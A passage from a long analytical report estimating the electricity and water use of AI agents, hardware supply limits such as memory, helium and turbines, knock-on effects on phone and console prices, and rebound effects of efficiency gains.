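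Even if agents' use is at the top of the range, more than 200 TWh of the AI servers' electricity in 2026 goes to something other than text chat and agents. Experiments and training surely take a large part. Video, recommendation systems and partly idle chips may account for much of the rest, or the log-based estimates of agents' use may be too low. The IEA points to a similar gap between the tiny amount of power that chat needs and the tens of gigawatts that AI companies want to secure.

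The planned growth in data centres leaves room for many more agents. In the Base Case, the annual electricity use of AI-focused centres rises by at least 310 TWh by 2030. If agents used all of that extra electricity, they could complete about 5.7 billion tasks a day at 150 Wh each, or 57 billion if the energy per task fell by 90%.

Companies that run AI models could replace these guesses with measurements. Some have published energy figures for a chat prompt, but none of these companies has said how its electricity divides between training, chat, video and agents. A useful disclosure would give total accelerator electricity for the year, how much of it goes to running models, and how much of that goes to requests with many model calls. It would need averages as well as medians, to capture the long tasks. Many chatbots now search the web or run code before they answer, which makes it hard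 to separate chat from agents. Companies could avoid having to agree on a boundary by reporting electricity by the number of model calls per prompt.

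## Measurements of water use

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and many data centres remove that heat by evaporating water. AI also depends on water indirectly, because most gas, coal and nuclear power stations need it for cooling and chip factories need very pure water to clean silicon wafers. Like energy figures, water figures therefore depend on what the measurement includes, but they also depend on what "use" means.

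### Withdrawal and consumption

Withdrawal is the water a facility takes from a river, an aquifer or a water utility. Consumption is the part it doesn't return, mostly because the water evaporates. The two differ most at power stations. A plant that runs river water through its cooling system once and then releases it withdraws a lot of water but consumes little. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review of 31 studies, cites withdrawals that can reach 200 litres or more per kWh, but consumption of less than 5. The electricity for a 150 Wh agent task could therefore involve 30 litres of withdrawal but less than one litre of consumption.

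Data centres withdraw far less water than power stations but return a smaller share of it. In *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), the Pacific Institute, a water research organisation, compiled figures for 65 sites, most likely large ones. The median site withdrew about 458,000 litres a day, and the largest nearly 15 million. Among the 36 sites that also reported consumption, the median site consumed 74% of what it withdrew. US public water supplies lose about 12% on average. About three quarters of the water the 65 sites withdrew was of drinking quality.

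### How cooling trades water for electricity

In a cooling tower, warm water falls through a stream of outside air and some of it evaporates. Each litre that evaporates absorbs about 0.67 kWh of heat, so a tower that cooled by evaporation alone would consume about 1.5 litres per kWh of heat removed. A dry cooler blows air over closed pipes and evaporates nothing. On hot days it often needs a chiller as well, a large refrigeration machine that uses more electricity.

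According to company figures reported in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), water-cooled data centres can use 25 to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. The reported gap over a whole year is smaller. In Nevada, a site that mostly avoids evaporation had a PUE 6.4 to 10.2% higher than a site of the same company that relies on it.

Suppose a site has a PUE of 1.1 and evaporates 1.1 litres of water per kWh of computing. Dry cooling eliminates that evaporation but raises the PUE by 10%, to 1.21, which adds 0.11 kWh of electricity. If power stations consume 4.5 litres per kWh, they consume about 0.5 litres more. Dry cooling still saves about 0.6 litres overall, but it moves some of the water consumption to the power stations and adds to the grid's load when demand is already high.

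A data centre with "closed-loop" cooling can still use a lot of water. The liquid that cools the chips stays in its pipes, and Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt data centre takes at most 1.5 million litres, about what eight US homes use indoors in a year. But the equipment that releases the heat outdoors may still evaporate water. One data centre under construction in Indiana recirculates the same water past its servers, but its operator has secured 30 million litres a day for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather.

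AI hardware could weaken the trade-off, because liquid-cooled chips can run warm. If the cooling liquid can enter the racks at 45°C, a dry cooler works without a chiller until the outside air reaches about 40°C. The operator of a large AI site in Wisconsin requested cooling water only for the servers that don't run AI.

### National estimates

Analysts usually calculate a country's total as

**water consumed = computing electricity × (on-site litres per kWh + PUE × litres per kWh generated)**

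The most cited American figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024). The report estimated that US data centres consumed 64 billion litres of water on site in 2023, and that power stations consumed another 800 billion to supply them, according to The Conversation's *Data centers consume massive amounts of water* (2025). The laboratory estimated that the data centres used 176 TWh of electricity that year, so they consumed about 0.36 litres per kWh on site and 4.5 at power stations. It expected on-site water consumption to double or even quadruple by 2028.

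The June 2026 update by Smith and colleagues revises the electricity estimates but not the water estimates, and mentions water resources as a topic for future research. Its growth figures imply electricity use of about 168 TWh in 2023, which would lower the water estimates by roughly 4% if nothing else changed.

Forecasts vary much more. Masanet combined the low and high scenarios of one electricity forecast with the lowest and highest values that the reviewed studies use for the other factors, to show how far apart two estimates for the United States in 2030 could be:

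| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Computing electricity | 295 TWh | 612 TWh |
| Water on site, per kWh | 0.22 litres | 2.5 litres |
| PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| Water at power stations, per kWh | 1.11 litres | 7.6 litres |
| Total consumption | 0.4 trillion litres | 9.7 trillion litres |

The top of this 24-fold range is hard to defend. Smith and colleagues put the average American PUE at 1.45 in 2024 and expect it to fall. The figure of 7.6 litres is based on data from 1995 to 2000.

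Hydropower causes much of the disagreement about how much water power stations use. Reservoirs lose water to evaporation, and assigning all of this loss to electricity gives 84 litres per kWh in one American dataset. Subtracting what the land would have lost without the dam, and dividing the rest among electricity, irrigation and the reservoir's other uses, gives 4.3 litres. Most of the studies Masanet reviewed include no explanation of which method produced their figures.

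It is unclear whether other studies report withdrawal or consumption. Ceres, a group that works with investors, forecasts that data centres' indirect water use could rise by 4.1 to 7.6 trillion gallons by 2030, according to Facilities Dive. That is 19 to 36 times Berkeley Lab's estimate of indirect consumption in 2023, but even the laboratory's highest electricity forecast implies only about a fivefold increase. The Ceres figure must therefore include withdrawals or add up several years.

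### From a Gemini prompt to an agent task

Company reports mostly cover on-site water use. Han and colleagues calculate that five hyperscale operators consumed between 0.10 and 1.36 litres of water per kWh of computing in 2024, and 0.55 overall. Climate and cooling systems probably explain most of the difference between operators.

Elsworth and colleagues report that a median Gemini prompt consumes 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. Mytton explains in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google metered the energy but calculated the water from an average for its data centres. The figure covers only cooling at the data centre. Experts told The Verge that Google had left out key data, and one accused the company of "hiding the critical information". At Berkeley Lab's average, power stations would add about 1.1 millilitres and raise the total about fivefold.

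Google's figures imply that about 1.1 millilitres of water are used on site per watt-hour. The table applies that ratio, plus 4.5 millilitres per watt-hour for power stations, to an agent task that uses 150 watt-hours.

| Use | On site | Power stations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent task | 0.16 litres | 0.68 litres | 0.84 litres |
| Ten tasks | 1.6 litres | 6.8 litres | 8.4 litres |
| Ten tasks a day for a billion people, per day | 1.6 billion litres | 6.8 billion litres | 8.4 billion litres |
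| The same, per year | 0.6 trillion litres | 2.5 trillion litres | 3.1 trillion litres |

One task consumes between 0.2 and 1.3 litres of water, based on the lowest and highest hyperscale figures and Masanet's range for power stations. This range doesn't include uncertainty about the 150 Wh.

An average US home uses 522 litres of water a day indoors but returns most of it to the sewer. If the home consumes 5 to 15% of that water, the range Han and colleagues give for urban homes, it consumes 26 to 78 litres a day. Ten agent tasks a day by a resident would consume another 8.4 litres, mostly at distant power stations.

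The national statistics that Han and colleagues cite imply that American farmers withdraw roughly 400 billion litres of water a day for irrigation. The agents of a billion people would consume about 2% of that amount. Some irrigation water flows back to rivers and aquifers, so the agents' share would be higher if only consumption were compared. If crops consumed half of the water withdrawn, the share would be about 4%.

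None of these figures includes the water used by chip factories, because there is too little data. Only four of Masanet's 31 studies quantify the water used in manufacturing. Han and colleagues cite a study in which the supply chain accounts for over 99% of one large technology company's water footprint. That supply chain covers much more than AI chips, so the study doesn't give a figure per chip or per task, but it suggests that the omission could be large.

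### Is the problem overstated?

*The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that new cooling systems need little or no water and that power stations are the larger issue. The estimates support the second point, with indirect consumption 2.4 to 12 times as large as direct consumption in the studies that Cooley and Shimabuku cite.

The water data centres use directly may affect households more than the larger amount used to generate their electricity. Han and colleagues point out that data centres usually draw on the same treated supply as homes, while power stations mostly use water that isn't fit to drink. Power stations' water use can still affect farmers and rivers. Kirsten James of Ceres told Latitude Media that much of the electricity comes from areas exposed to water stress and drought.

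Defenders of the industry often compare data centres' water use with that of hamburgers or golf courses. Han and colleagues object that a hamburger's water footprint includes the rain that fell on the cattle's feed, and that under 2% of the footprint may come from public water systems. Drinking water makes up around 10% or less of the water that golf courses use.

Comparisons can also unintentionally understate data centres' water consumption. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, equates US data centres' direct consumption in 2023 with the household water use of 580,000 Americans. But households return most of the water they use, as Masanet notes about such comparisons. If they consume 5 to 15% of it, the data centres consumed as much as about 4 to 12 million people do at home.

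Industry groups also cite a Virginia study to argue that most data centres use no more water than a large office building. In Cooley and Shimabuku's sample, however, 91% of sites withdrew more than the average large office building, and the median site withdrew 6.7 times as much. The claims could both be right, because the sample comes mainly from big technology companies and many data centres in Northern Virginia use dry cooling. The office figures also date from 2012.

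### Peak demand

Even without gains in efficiency, Han and colleagues expect US data centres to account for only 0.6 to 1.1% of withdrawals from public water systems in 2030, though 4 to 7% of consumption. Their main concern is water demand on the hottest days. A water utility needs enough pumps, pipes and treatment plants to meet the highest daily demand, and data centres that evaporate water only in hot weather concentrate their use in a few weeks.

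According to utility records, one data centre in Iowa withdrew 4.3 times as much water in its peak month as in its average month from 2022 to 2025, a larger swing than at the utility's other big customers. It used little water in the cooler months but was still the utility's largest annual user in both 2024 and 2025. At the Wisconsin AI site, the requested peak is about 30 times the average, because the site needs cooling water for at most 480 hours a year. Dry cooling supplemented by evaporative cooling on hot days can therefore cut annual water use but still leave the utility with a large peak to plan for.

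Han and colleagues estimate the capacity that data centres need as

**peak capacity = average daily withdrawal × peaking factor**

The projections use a peaking factor of 4.5. In the middle case without efficiency gains, withdrawals average 1.2 billion litres a day in 2030 and require a daily capacity of 5.3 billion litres. That is 4.1 billion more than in 2024. For comparison, New York City supplies about 3.8 billion litres a day. Across the growth cases, the increase in capacity ranges from 2.6 to 5.5 billion litres a day, at a cost of $7 billion to $58 billion. If water use per kWh fell by 10% a year, the increase would be 0.9 to 2.3 billion litres a day.

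The estimate is for the capacity operators would reserve, including a safety margin, rather than the water they would use. Some utilities already have spare capacity, and the hottest day doesn't arrive everywhere at once. In Northern Virginia, which has many data centres, their combined peak is about 3.5 to 3.7 times the average. Using that factor nationwide would lower the required capacity by about a fifth.

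### Newton County, Georgia

Moving water over long distances is rarely practical, so water utilities can't share spare capacity across the country as power companies can. Water use that is a small share of the national total can therefore be more than one county can supply.

In 2025, the developer of a data centre in Newton County, Georgia, reportedly requested about 23 million litres of water a day from the system that also serves the county's residents. The request could have used all the county's surplus, and the existing infrastructure couldn't supply that much. A representative of the water authority said, "We just don't have the water." The county then needed upgrades to serve new industrial users and future growth. Without outside funding, the upgrades were projected to raise water rates by 33% over two years, compared with the usual increase of about 2% a year.

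The request and the lack of capacity were real, but the rate increase was a projection, and people feared a shortage for residents if the county agreed. The 23 million litres a day was also a peak figure. If peak use were six times the average, as is common for new sites, average use would be under 4 million litres a day.

A developer in this position can pay for new water infrastructure, build elsewhere or switch to dry cooling. Dry cooling cuts the site's reported water use to almost nothing but raises its electricity use, most of all on the summer afternoons when the grid has the least spare capacity.

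## Chips, memory and power equipment as limits on the number of agents

A handful of companies supply the world's chips and memory, so a shortage of either slows every data centre, whereas a shortage of water or grid power can stop a single one. For the next year or two, hardware supply may limit the number of AI agents more than demand for their work does.

### From wafer to working agent

The supply of the scarcest part limits how fast AI computing capacity can grow. An AI chip is made on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon onto which a factory etches circuits. Other factories make memory chips the same way. During packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Server makers then combine these packages with ordinary processors and more memory, and the finished servers go into a building that needs transformers, cooling and either a grid connection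 or its own power plant.

Most of the lead times below come from the IEA. The August estimate comes from Samsung's finance chief, who expected the memory chip shortage to deepen in 2027, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026). The December estimate comes from the market-research firm IDC, whose forecast Gangwar summarises in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026).

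| Step | Lead time or outlook | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New chip factory | About 2 years | April 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Short until at least late 2027 | April 2026 |
| Memory chips in general | Tight through 2028 | August 2026 |
| Memory chips in general | Relief in the second half of 2028 | December 2026 |
| Transformers | 2–3 years | April 2026 |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years | April 2026 |
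| Grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places | April 2026 |

The step with the longest wait may not be the one that limits the number of agents today. A data centre that opens this year may have secured its transformers and grid connection years ago, but it still needs memory now. In 2025, packaging capacity was one of the main constraints on AI chips. Memory then became the tighter constraint, with stocks falling from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' supply a year later.

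The bottleneck will probably move again, from memory to power equipment. New memory factories should open in 2028, but a gas turbine ordered in April 2026 would arrive around 2031. A company that waits for memory to become plentiful before it orders power equipment could have servers without the power to run them.

### Why memory ran short

HBM consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the working memory that phones and computers also use. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of conventional DRAM. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of HBM in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. The HBM in one 2027 system will therefore take about as much wafer capacity as 3,000 gigabytes of conventional DRAM, enough for 375 phones with 8 gigabytes each.

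Agents also need a lot of conventional memory (DRAM), because they run commands, tests and other tools on ordinary processors (CPUs). In the laboratory test by Luo and colleagues, CPUs drew about a quarter of the server's power. AI data centres used to have about four GPUs for every CPU, but now have two and are moving towards one, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, each CPU has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

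The prices fit this explanation. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while revenue from DDR, the standard memory in servers and PCs, grew by 500%. Counterpoint attributes "unprecedented demand for conventional DRAM" to agentic AI, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. But how much agents contributed to the rise is hard to tell, because manufacturers also moved production from conventional memory to HBM, which would have raised conventional memory prices even without agents.

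The IEA reports that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Contract prices began rising later and kept climbing. The price of a common 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The average DRAM price reached $1.90 per gigabit, up from $0.20–0.30 before the shortage.

Supply has barely responded. In the third quarter of 2026, manufacturers shipped only about 4% more DRAM than in the second. DRAM revenue rose by 24.5% over the same period, to more than $192 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). This implies that the average price rose by about 20%.

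Large cloud companies have partly protected themselves from rising DRAM prices with multi-year contracts. Price caps in these contracts cover nearly half of all purchases, according to the research firm TrendForce in 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). TrendForce still expects conventional DRAM contract prices to rise another 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter. Some in the industry think prices are close to their peak, but hardly anyone predicts a fall.

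### Helium

Chip factories use helium to cool their equipment and keep it free of contamination, and for advanced chips no other gas does both jobs as well. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its main production site. The world temporarily lost around a third of its helium production, and by March, reports put the lasting cut to Qatar's annual exports at about 14%. The partial closure of the Strait of Hormuz also delayed shipments.

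Taiwan and South Korea, which make a large majority of the world's advanced chips, had bought more than half their helium from the Gulf. Their manufacturers drew on stocks and turned to other suppliers. DRAM shipments still rose in the third quarter, so the disruption doesn't seem to have cut total memory output by then, though it may have raised costs or slowed growth.

### Turbines, transformers and money

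Developers who can't get a grid connection soon enough can build gas power stations on site, but this adds to the queue for gas turbines. Worldwide turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, the IEA reports. A site that relies on its own turbines also needs sp

ares for repairs and sudden changes in load. The IEA estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of onsite capacity. Satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the American projects. By 2030, onsite gas may power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres, mostly in the United States.

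AI servers can also change their power draw by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, so data centres need batteries to smooth the load. The IEA expects 20 to 25 gigawatts of these batteries by 2030. Batteries, transformers and power electronics depend on materials and parts that other industries also use, some of which come from a few producers, notably in China.

Even with enough equipment, companies might run short of money. An advanced AI data centre, including its chips, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant. At that price, 25 gigawatts would cost $1 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The leading cloud companies plan to invest $715 billion in 2026, enough for 14 to 18 gigawatts if they spent it all on such sites. Other companies are investing too, but higher memory prices reduce the capacity any budget can buy.

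### How many users 25 gigawatts can support

Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that current HBM production can supply at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. The IEA's central projection stays broadly within that limit, with about 20 gigawatts of new AI servers in 2030. In that projection, annual accelerator shipments rise 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, an average of 17% a year.

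Hausfather's agents drew an average of 125 watts over eight weeks, day and night. If all of a year's new servers ran agents for users like him, they could support

**25 gigawatts ÷ 125 watts = 200 million users**

The answer depends heavily on the energy per task and on how many of the servers run agents rather than train models or generate video. The table assumes that each user's agents keep doing the same number of tasks.

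| Energy per task | Average draw per user | Users if all new servers run agents | Users if a fifth do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower | 12.5 W | 2 billion | 400 million |
| As in Hausfather's log | 125 W | 200 million | 40 million |
| Ten times higher | 1,250 W | 20 million | 4 million |

Changes of this size are plausible in both directions, since the energy used by Google's median chat prompt fell 33-fold, and Hausfather's and Couch's median sessions differed by a factor of 15.

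Even at today's energy per task, 200 million is a rough figure. Hausfather's uncertainty range of 50 to 246 watts gives between 100 million and 500 million users. Servers also rarely run at full power. If they averaged 60% of their maximum, the new servers would draw 15 gigawatts and support 120 million users.

If everyone's agents worked during the same eight hours, the threefold peak in demand would cut the number of users from 200 million to 67 million. Users in different time zones, or tasks that can wait until night, would bring the number back up. This correction overlaps with the one for average load, because servers kept for busy hours are idle at other times. Multiplying the two would count some of that idle capacity twice.

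Agents that work without pause need much more power. In the Navier–Stokes run, each agent may have drawn up to 1,500 watts continuously. At that rate, a year's new servers could run about 17 million such agents.

These numbers are for a single year's production, but servers last for several years. Two years at the ceiling would add 50 gigawatts, enough for 400 million heavy users. The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres, counting all servers in use by then, will consume 465 TWh in 2030, an average of 53 gigawatts. If agents used all of it, that could support about 425 million people at Hausfather's level. Most adults in the world could use agents that heavily by 2030 only if each task used much less energy than it does now.

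### What efficiency does when supply is fixed

When customers want more work than the servers can do, a more efficient agent lets the operator complete more tasks with the same electricity. Suppose a company's servers use at most 150 megawatt-hours a day. At 150 Wh per task they complete a million tasks, but customers want three million. The company's consumption is

**electricity used = the smaller of (tasks wanted × energy per task) and server capacity**

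| Energy per task | Tasks completed per day | Electricity per day |
|---|---|---|
| 150 Wh | 1 million | 150 MWh |
| 75 Wh | 2 million | 150 MWh |
| 50 Wh | 3 million | 150 MWh |
| 25 Wh | 3 million | 75 MWh |

The first two thirds of the saving go to clearing the backlog. Consumption falls only after that, and only if customers still want no more than three million tasks.

The example assumes that a task that uses less energy also occupies the hardware for less time, which isn't true of every improvement. Tests by Yuan and colleagues showed that lowering a GPU's clock speed can save electricity with little effect on output. If memory limits the number of agents, this saving doesn't make room for more of them, so total electricity consumption falls.

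Suppose a server has 1,000 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If the model takes up 600 gigabytes and each active agent's context needs 10, the server can hold 40 agents at once. Halving the memory per context would raise that number to 80, but halving the electricity per token would not change it. While memory is scarce, operators therefore have a strong reason to compress contexts, share servers and use smaller models. At a site with spare servers but no spare grid capacity, saving electricity makes room for more agents.

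While the shortage lasts, it also limits how much electricity agents can use in total. But AI servers still take memory away from other products, because some of that memory comes from factories that would otherwise supply phone and computer makers.

### Phones, computers and consoles

AI orders and long-term supply agreements now take up about half of the world's capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the memory used for storage. Device makers have to compete for the rest. In the third quarter of 2026, phone shipments were 22% lower than a year earlier, the largest annual fall for any quarter on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). IDC estimates that memory costs rose by about 350% in a year. Its December forecasts, as Gangwar reports them, are:

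| | Shipments, 2026 | Shipments, 2027 | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | −14%, to about 1.09 billion | −12.6%, to 953 million | +28.7% in 2026, +16.5% in 2027 |
| PCs | −13.9%, to 255 million | −11.2%, to 227 million | +15.7% in 2027 |

The average phone would therefore cost about $455 in 2025, $585 in 2026 and $682 in 2027. Part of this increase comes from cheap models disappearing, which raises the average even if nobody pays more for the same phone. But IDC also expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10 to 30%.

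Counterpoint forecasts almost the same fall in phone shipments for 2026, 13.9%, but a fall of only 6% for 2027, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). The duration of the damage is therefore less certain than its size so far.

Buyers of cheap phones lose the most. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025, and IDC forecasts 285 million in 2026 and 180 million in 2027. The forecast drop of 248 million in 2026 is larger than the fall in the whole market, about 180 million. Some of these phones now cost $200 or more, while others are no longer on sale. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by only 2.8% in 2027.

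Game consoles have followed the same pattern. US console sales fell by 39% in July 2026 as memory costs pushed the average price to $542, according to Tom's Hardware's *Spending on physical games falls to lowest on record since 1995*. Tom's Hardware's *Console market craters as Xbox sales crash 33%* reports prices of $800 for the Xbox Series X and $900 for the PlayStation 5 Pro. Sony sold fewer PlayStation consoles, but its revenue from the hardware still grew by 17%, according to TechSpot's *Consoles are more expensive than ever, and fewer people are buying them* (2026). The memory shortage is probably not the only cause of the fall in sales, because this console generation dates from 2020 and sales usually decline late in a generation.

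On a podcast in October, Altman called it "quite terrible" that home computers hold so much of a scarce supply of DRAM, according to TechRadar. *Sam Altman is upset at you for hoarding RAM* (Moon, 2026) reports that he objected because people barely use it. The argument has some merit, because a home computer is idle for most of the day, while a data centre can share its memory among many users. But people pay for memory that is available whenever they need it, works offline and keeps their files private. After a backlash, Altman wrote, "I want you to have so much RAM", and said his words had been taken out of context.

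IDC calls demand from AI data centres the main cause of the decline in phones and PCs. That demand comes from all AI, and nobody has published how much of the memory agents use. Agents probably use between 2% and 20% of AI servers' electricity, so it would be wrong to blame them for the whole increase in phone prices. Their share of the memory could be higher, since they keep long contexts ready and need more CPUs.

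The shortage also makes it harder to run agents on phones and laptops, which is one of the more frugal ways to run them. Small models can run on these devices without a data centre, but they need plenty of memory. Counterpoint reports that phone makers are putting less memory in their phones to contain costs.

### Resources used in making the hardware

Most published energy figures for AI leave out the electricity, helium, metals and pure water used to make the hardware. The water figures also leave out this pure water. Much of the electricity comes from the grids of Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI processors, used about 25 TWh in 2023, close to 9% of Taiwan's consumption and equal to about 5% of what the world's data centres used in 2025. AI processors were only a small part of its business at the time. Memory production draws more on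 the grid in South Korea, where Samsung and SK hynix are based. They earned 67% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, although some of their factories are in China.

Making a gigabyte of HBM probably takes more electricity, water and gas than making a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and about three times as much of each if every wafer needs roughly the same amounts. Memory prices are a poor guide to resource use. The DDR5 chip that cost $48 in September 2026 took about as much silicon and electricity to make as the one that cost $8.70 eleven months earlier.

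The longer hardware stays in use, the less energy its manufacturing adds to each agent task. Suppose a server takes 10 MWh to make and uses 64 MWh a year. Manufacturing then adds about 3% to its electricity use if it runs for five years, and 8% if the operator replaces it after two.

Data center operators who have used all the power their grid connection can supply have a reason to replace chips early. The work that leading AI chips do per watt has grown by 30 to 40% a year, so a new chip does 2.2 to 2.7 times as much per watt as one that is three years older. An operator who can't get more power can therefore more than double a site's output by replacing three-year-old chips. The upgrade doesn't increase the site's electricity use, but it takes new processors and memory from a supply that is already short.

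## Does efficiency lower total use? Evidence on rebound

When power and chips are not in short supply, the effect of efficiency on total electricity use depends on how much more computing people buy as it gets cheaper. The English economist William Stanley Jevons studied the same problem with coal in *The Coal Question* (1865). He argued that better steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption by making steam power cheap enough for many more uses. He also pointed to Scottish ironmakers, who between 1830 and 1863 cut the coal needed for a ton of iron to less than a third. Their total coal consumption still rose tenfold, so their output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

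Railways and shipbuilders would have bought more iron in those years even at the old price, so efficiency can't explain the whole rise. Economists have to estimate how much coal Scotland would have burned with the old furnaces, because nobody can observe it. For the same reason, it's hard to say how much of AI's growth comes from lower prices.

Economists measure rebound as the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels. If a more efficient engine should save 100 tons of coal, but it saves only 70 because steam is cheaper and people use more of it, the rebound is 30%. When rebound exceeds 100%, total use rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox or backfire.

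*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) cites a survey that separates direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound. Suppose agent tasks become cheaper for an accounting firm. The rebound is direct if the firm orders more agent tasks, and indirect if it spends the savings on something else that uses energy, such as flights. Economy-wide rebound includes both, along with the effects of cheaper accounting on other firms' prices, output and growth. Data from AI marketplaces can show only direct rebound.

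### The elasticity condition

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose energy per token falls by a factor g, the price falls by the same factor, and the elasticity ε stays constant. People then use g^ε times as many tokens, each with 1/g of the energy, so

**new total energy ÷ old total energy = g^ε ÷ g = g^(ε − 1)**

The total falls if ε is below 1, holds at exactly 1 and rises above 1. For a tenfold gain:

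| Price elasticity | Tokens used | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as many | Halves |
| 1.0 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.3 | 20 times as many | Doubles |

A fairly small difference in elasticity therefore produces a fourfold difference in energy use, and the gap widens with larger efficiency gains. After a hundredfold improvement, total energy use would be a quarter of its old level at an elasticity of 0.7 and four times its old level at 1.3.

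For small improvements, the direct rebound equals the elasticity, so an elasticity of 0.7 means a rebound of 70%. For large improvements, the two differ. In the first row of the table, efficiency alone would have saved 90%, but the actual saving is 50%, so the rebound is about 45%.

Total spending on tokens changes by the same factor as total energy, because price and energy per token fall together. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) state in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the Jevons paradox requires lower costs to raise total expenditure. Outsiders can't measure AI companies' electricity use directly, but spending is easier to track.

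### When electricity is a small part of the price

The derivation assumes that the price falls in step with energy per token, but electricity is only a small part of the cost of computing. An AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, or $8,000 to $10,000 a year when spread over five years. Electricity to run that kilowatt all year at 8 cents per kWh costs about $700, roughly 7% of the combined cost.

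Suppose an improvement saves electricity and nothing else. At a 7% share, a tenfold gain lowers the price by only 6%. Token use rises by 5 to 9% across the three elasticities in the table, and total energy falls by about 89% in every case. For small improvements,

**direct rebound = price elasticity × electricity's share of the price**

If electricity is 7% of the cost, the price elasticity of demand would have to exceed 14 before saving electricity increased total electricity use. Better cooling and lower clock speeds are close to this case, so their savings should mostly last.

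Using a smaller model or running servers closer to capacity saves chip time as well as electricity. The hardware cost per token therefore also falls, and the price can drop by almost the same proportion as the energy use. Improvements of this kind are the most likely to cause a large rebound, and they produced most of Google's 33-fold gain.

Price wars and cheaper chips can make prices fall faster than energy use per token, so total energy use can rise even when the elasticity is well below 1. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of its new model, by about 80%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI reported that rewriting low-level code had helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. If energy per token had also fallen by 20%, total energy use would rise once customers used over 25% more tokens. After a fivefold price cut,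 that would take an elasticity of only about 0.14. OpenAI probably made other savings, so the real threshold is likely higher.

Hull and Sattath analyse a subsidy that lowers the price of computing without making it more efficient. Bitcoin miners use electricity on calculations that have no use outside mining. Some researchers propose replacing these with useful ones, such as the matrix multiplications that AI models run on, so that the mining reward would subsidise AI computing. In one of Hull and Sattath's examples, useful computing initially uses 1 unit of electricity and mining uses 0.25. The subsidy cuts the price of useful computing by a sixth, and its use rises by half because demand is very elastic. Total electricity use rises by 20%, from 1.25 units to 1.5, even though the calculations that served only mining are gone.

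### Cars, appliances, lighting and whole economies

Direct rebound for familiar products is usually modest. In *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2016) reviewed studies of cars and household appliances and found mostly values between about 5 and 40%. People with a more efficient car drive somewhat more, but their need to travel is limited, and they don't have more clothes to wash because each wash is cheaper. The review found little support for the idea that efficiency increases total energy use.

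Estimates for whole economies are higher. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and concluded that rebound may remove more than half of the expected energy savings. *Estimating the economy-wide rebound effect* (Bruns, Moneta and Stern, 2021) found a rebound of around 100% after four years in US time series, which would mean that efficiency gains saved almost no energy.

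These results also cover indirect spending and growth, so they don't contradict the studies of cars and appliances, but they are less certain. Many of the studies Brockway and colleagues reviewed simulate an economy, and their results depend on assumptions about how easily firms can substitute energy for labour and capital. Bruns and colleagues avoid those assumptions but have to rely on statistical patterns alone to separate efficiency improvements from everything else that moved US energy use. Their 100% estimate is also an average for the whole economy, and rebound in computing could be well above or below it.

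Lighting is a closer match to AI, since its price fell enormously and people found new uses for it. In *Seven Centuries of Energy Services*, Fouquet and Pearson (2006) estimate that by 2000 light in the United Kingdom cost less than 1/3,000 of its price in 1800, and that the average person used about 6,500 times as much. If lower prices explained all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 1.1. But income per person also rose 15-fold. Assuming light use would have grown in proportion to income if prices had stayed constant, the elasticity is about 0.76. The same history therefore supports either backfire or a lasting saving, depending on how much of the growth is attributed to rising income.

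In a later paper, Fouquet and Pearson estimated that the elasticity reached about 1.7 in the nineteenth century, when most homes were still dark in the evening, and fell in the twentieth, once people had about as much light as they wanted. AI agents may be at a similarly early stage.

### The plateau of 2010 to 2018

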